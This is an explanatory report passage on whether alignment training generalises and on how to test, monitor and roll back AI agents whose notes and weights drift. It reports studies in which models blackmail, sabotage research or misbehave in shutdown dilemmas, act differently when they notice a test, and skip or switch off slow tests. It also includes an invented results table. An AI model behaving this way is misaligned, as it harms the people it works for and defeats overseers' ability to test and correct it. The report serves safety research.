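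The results of training on advice data are the best evidence that alignment training can carry over to situations unlike the training data. In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it made misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

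Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. The benefits may not last as well when a company trains on its agents' logs, because that training mostly rewards finished work.

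In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which the effects of only some training sets carried over. In one example of this narrowness from *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name.

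OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more negative result. The researchers trained one model of about o4-mini's size on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well, a second on documents about AI systems choosing badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning, mathematics and code training, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model did best and the second did worst, as expected. On tests of agents at work, the three were indistinguishable on average, and in one chat test the second model did better than the first.

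The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's sequence is closer to the loop in which agents' notes are trained into a model's weights, because ordinary task training followed the lessons about good conduct. OpenAI's result gives developers a reason to do alignment training after each round of training on logs, as well as at the start.

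Even then, alignment training may not affect the habit of skipping slow tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it, and skipping slow tests is closer to that than to blackmail. According to The Decoder, Li and colleagues' method cut misbehaviour in shutdown dilemmas from 54 to 7 per cent in the open model Qwen3-32B, but they did not test whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning.

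The source of the training examples also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a Claude model wrote the advice used as training examples, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. Without the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the dilemmas. For the same reason, a company repeating alignment training should not let a model that may have drifted write its own training examples.

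Automation may reduce the work of doing this for every release. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude found fixes that improved the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. Direct training on dilemmas also raised scores on its target benchmark, so a developer would still need separate tests to see whether a fix carried over beyond the benchmark.

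### Testing with three sets of notes

When a new model skips tests, the cause may be in the notes, the weights or both. A developer can separate these by running the same tasks with the current notes, with no notes, and with a clean set. The clean set should be about as long as the current one and come from before the drift or from a careful reviewer. These invented results show how often a model might skip slow tests in each case, compared with 5 per cent for an older, sound model:

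| Where the habit is | Current notes | No notes | Clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the notes | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Only in the weights | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In both | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| In the weights, but triggered by having notes | 60% | 5% | 40% |

The run with current notes measures how the model behaves for users. Comparing the run without notes with the same run on the older model shows whether the weights have changed. The clean set separates the effect of the bad lines from the effect of having any notes, and it reveals the last case in the table, which a test without notes would miss. Similarly, Vo and colleagues' models stopped mentioning owls once the standard opening instruction was removed.

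A fourth run could use notes that tell the agent to run the tests. If the habit persists, correcting the text won't be enough. This is a realistic worry, since the phone agents Wu and colleagues trained followed an updated note only about half the time when it conflicted with what they had learned.

Researchers have used parts of this design. Tu tested a robot arm with and without its memory, and Zhao and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with neutral text of the same length. No known study has run all three conditions on a model trained on drifted logs. A developer needs about 430 tasks per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

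Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing versions.

Looking inside the model might catch changes that behavioural tests miss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after each update whether the internal features behind a safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, are still there. These features could weaken before the behaviour visibly changes. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking them through training.

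### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testing one version of a system shows only how that version behaves. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when systems keep learning, evaluators should study how they change over time, including how ordinary use could change them and how a particular agent is likely to change.

One proposal is to run copies of the system through long simulated histories, with simulated users who react to what it does. At intervals, evaluators would switch off learning, test the system, and switch learning on again. Developers could use the results to train a second program, a monitor, to forecast how a deployed system will change given its current state and upcoming work. They could pause or roll back learning when the monitor predicted a harmful change or its forecasts became unreliable.

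Forecasting may fail because small differences can grow quickly, as they do in long-range weather forecasts. If the difference between two copies doubles every round, 0.1 per cent becomes about 100 per cent in ten rounds. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour it can settle into, and a simulation may never reach the bad one. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single pair of diverging histories proves the problem exists, but no number of well-behaved histories can rule it out.

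Their remedy is to design systems that are easier to predict, for example with contractive updates. Write $F(z)$ for the state of a system after one round of learning from state $z$. The update is contractive if, for any two starting states given the same experience,

$$\|F(z_1) - F(z_2)\| \le q\,\|z_1 - z_2\| \quad \text{with } q < 1$$

so that differences shrink with every round. In such a system, an old drift fades once its cause is gone. Useful lessons fade in the same way unless later experience repeats them, which is a high price for a system meant to learn.

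Months of accumulated memory are hard to reproduce in a test. Mallen notes that a developer might be able to build an artificial store as large as the real one, but it would still lack the real one's history. In real use, agents have repeatedly chosen to keep each note, and those choices may have favoured a particular value. A deployment also involves far more work than any audit can feasibly simulate.

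The developer can copy the real notes and test those, but the copy only covers their history up to that day. Mallen suggests repeating audits during deployment, but admits that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model.

The loop from notes to weights is easier to follow than some of the systems Pacchiardi and colleagues consider, in which every user's copy learns separately. A developer who releases one shared model per generation can test each release, and should compare it with a fixed older version. If each version scores only 0.1 points lower than the last, comparing consecutive versions won't reveal a worrying drop, but with a release every five hours the score would fall about 14 points in a month. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a limit on this kind of cumulative change, with automatic re-evaluation when a model has moved too far from the version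 that evaluators tested. It also warns that a system that keeps learning may learn from the tests, so test logs should stay out of the training data.

OpenAI tracks results on a fixed set of evaluations across model generations and follows signs of misalignment step by step during reinforcement learning. This can show when a known problem returns. To catch a new habit, such as skipping one company's slow software tests, someone must first think of an evaluation for it.

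### Rolling back

Restoring old weights removes even the habits that nobody has found, but it also removes everything useful the model has learned since those weights were saved. Storing old versions costs little. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours for a month would take about 20 terabytes.

Choosing which version to restore is harder. If the habit appeared suddenly and stayed, the developer can test the middle version without notes, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This finds the first bad version among 144 in about eight tests. A slow drift has no first bad version, so the developer has to decide how much drift to accept.

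Rollback fails if the restored model gets the same notes. Its agents read the line about slow tests and skip those tests on the first day, and the next model learns from their logs to skip them too. In the small model of the loop, restoring the weights sets $w$ to zero but leaves $m$ unchanged. A developer therefore has to restore or clean the notes and skills along with the weights, and keep the affected logs out of the next training run.

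The developer could recover the useful learning by retraining the restored model on later logs that the bad note did not influence. Provenance records would make this possible, though any filter has limits, and no known experiment has tried it on drifted notes. Editing the weights directly would be quicker. Blank and colleagues partly removed a student model's preference this way, but they knew what the preference was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody can yet reliably remove harmful patterns from a model's weights.

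Some of the drift may also be outside both the notes and the weights. Mallen counts shared codebases and workplace chats as long-term memory, since agents read them and write to them. If an agent switched off the slow tests in a project's settings, they will still be off for the next agent that opens the project, even after the developer has restored the notes and weights.
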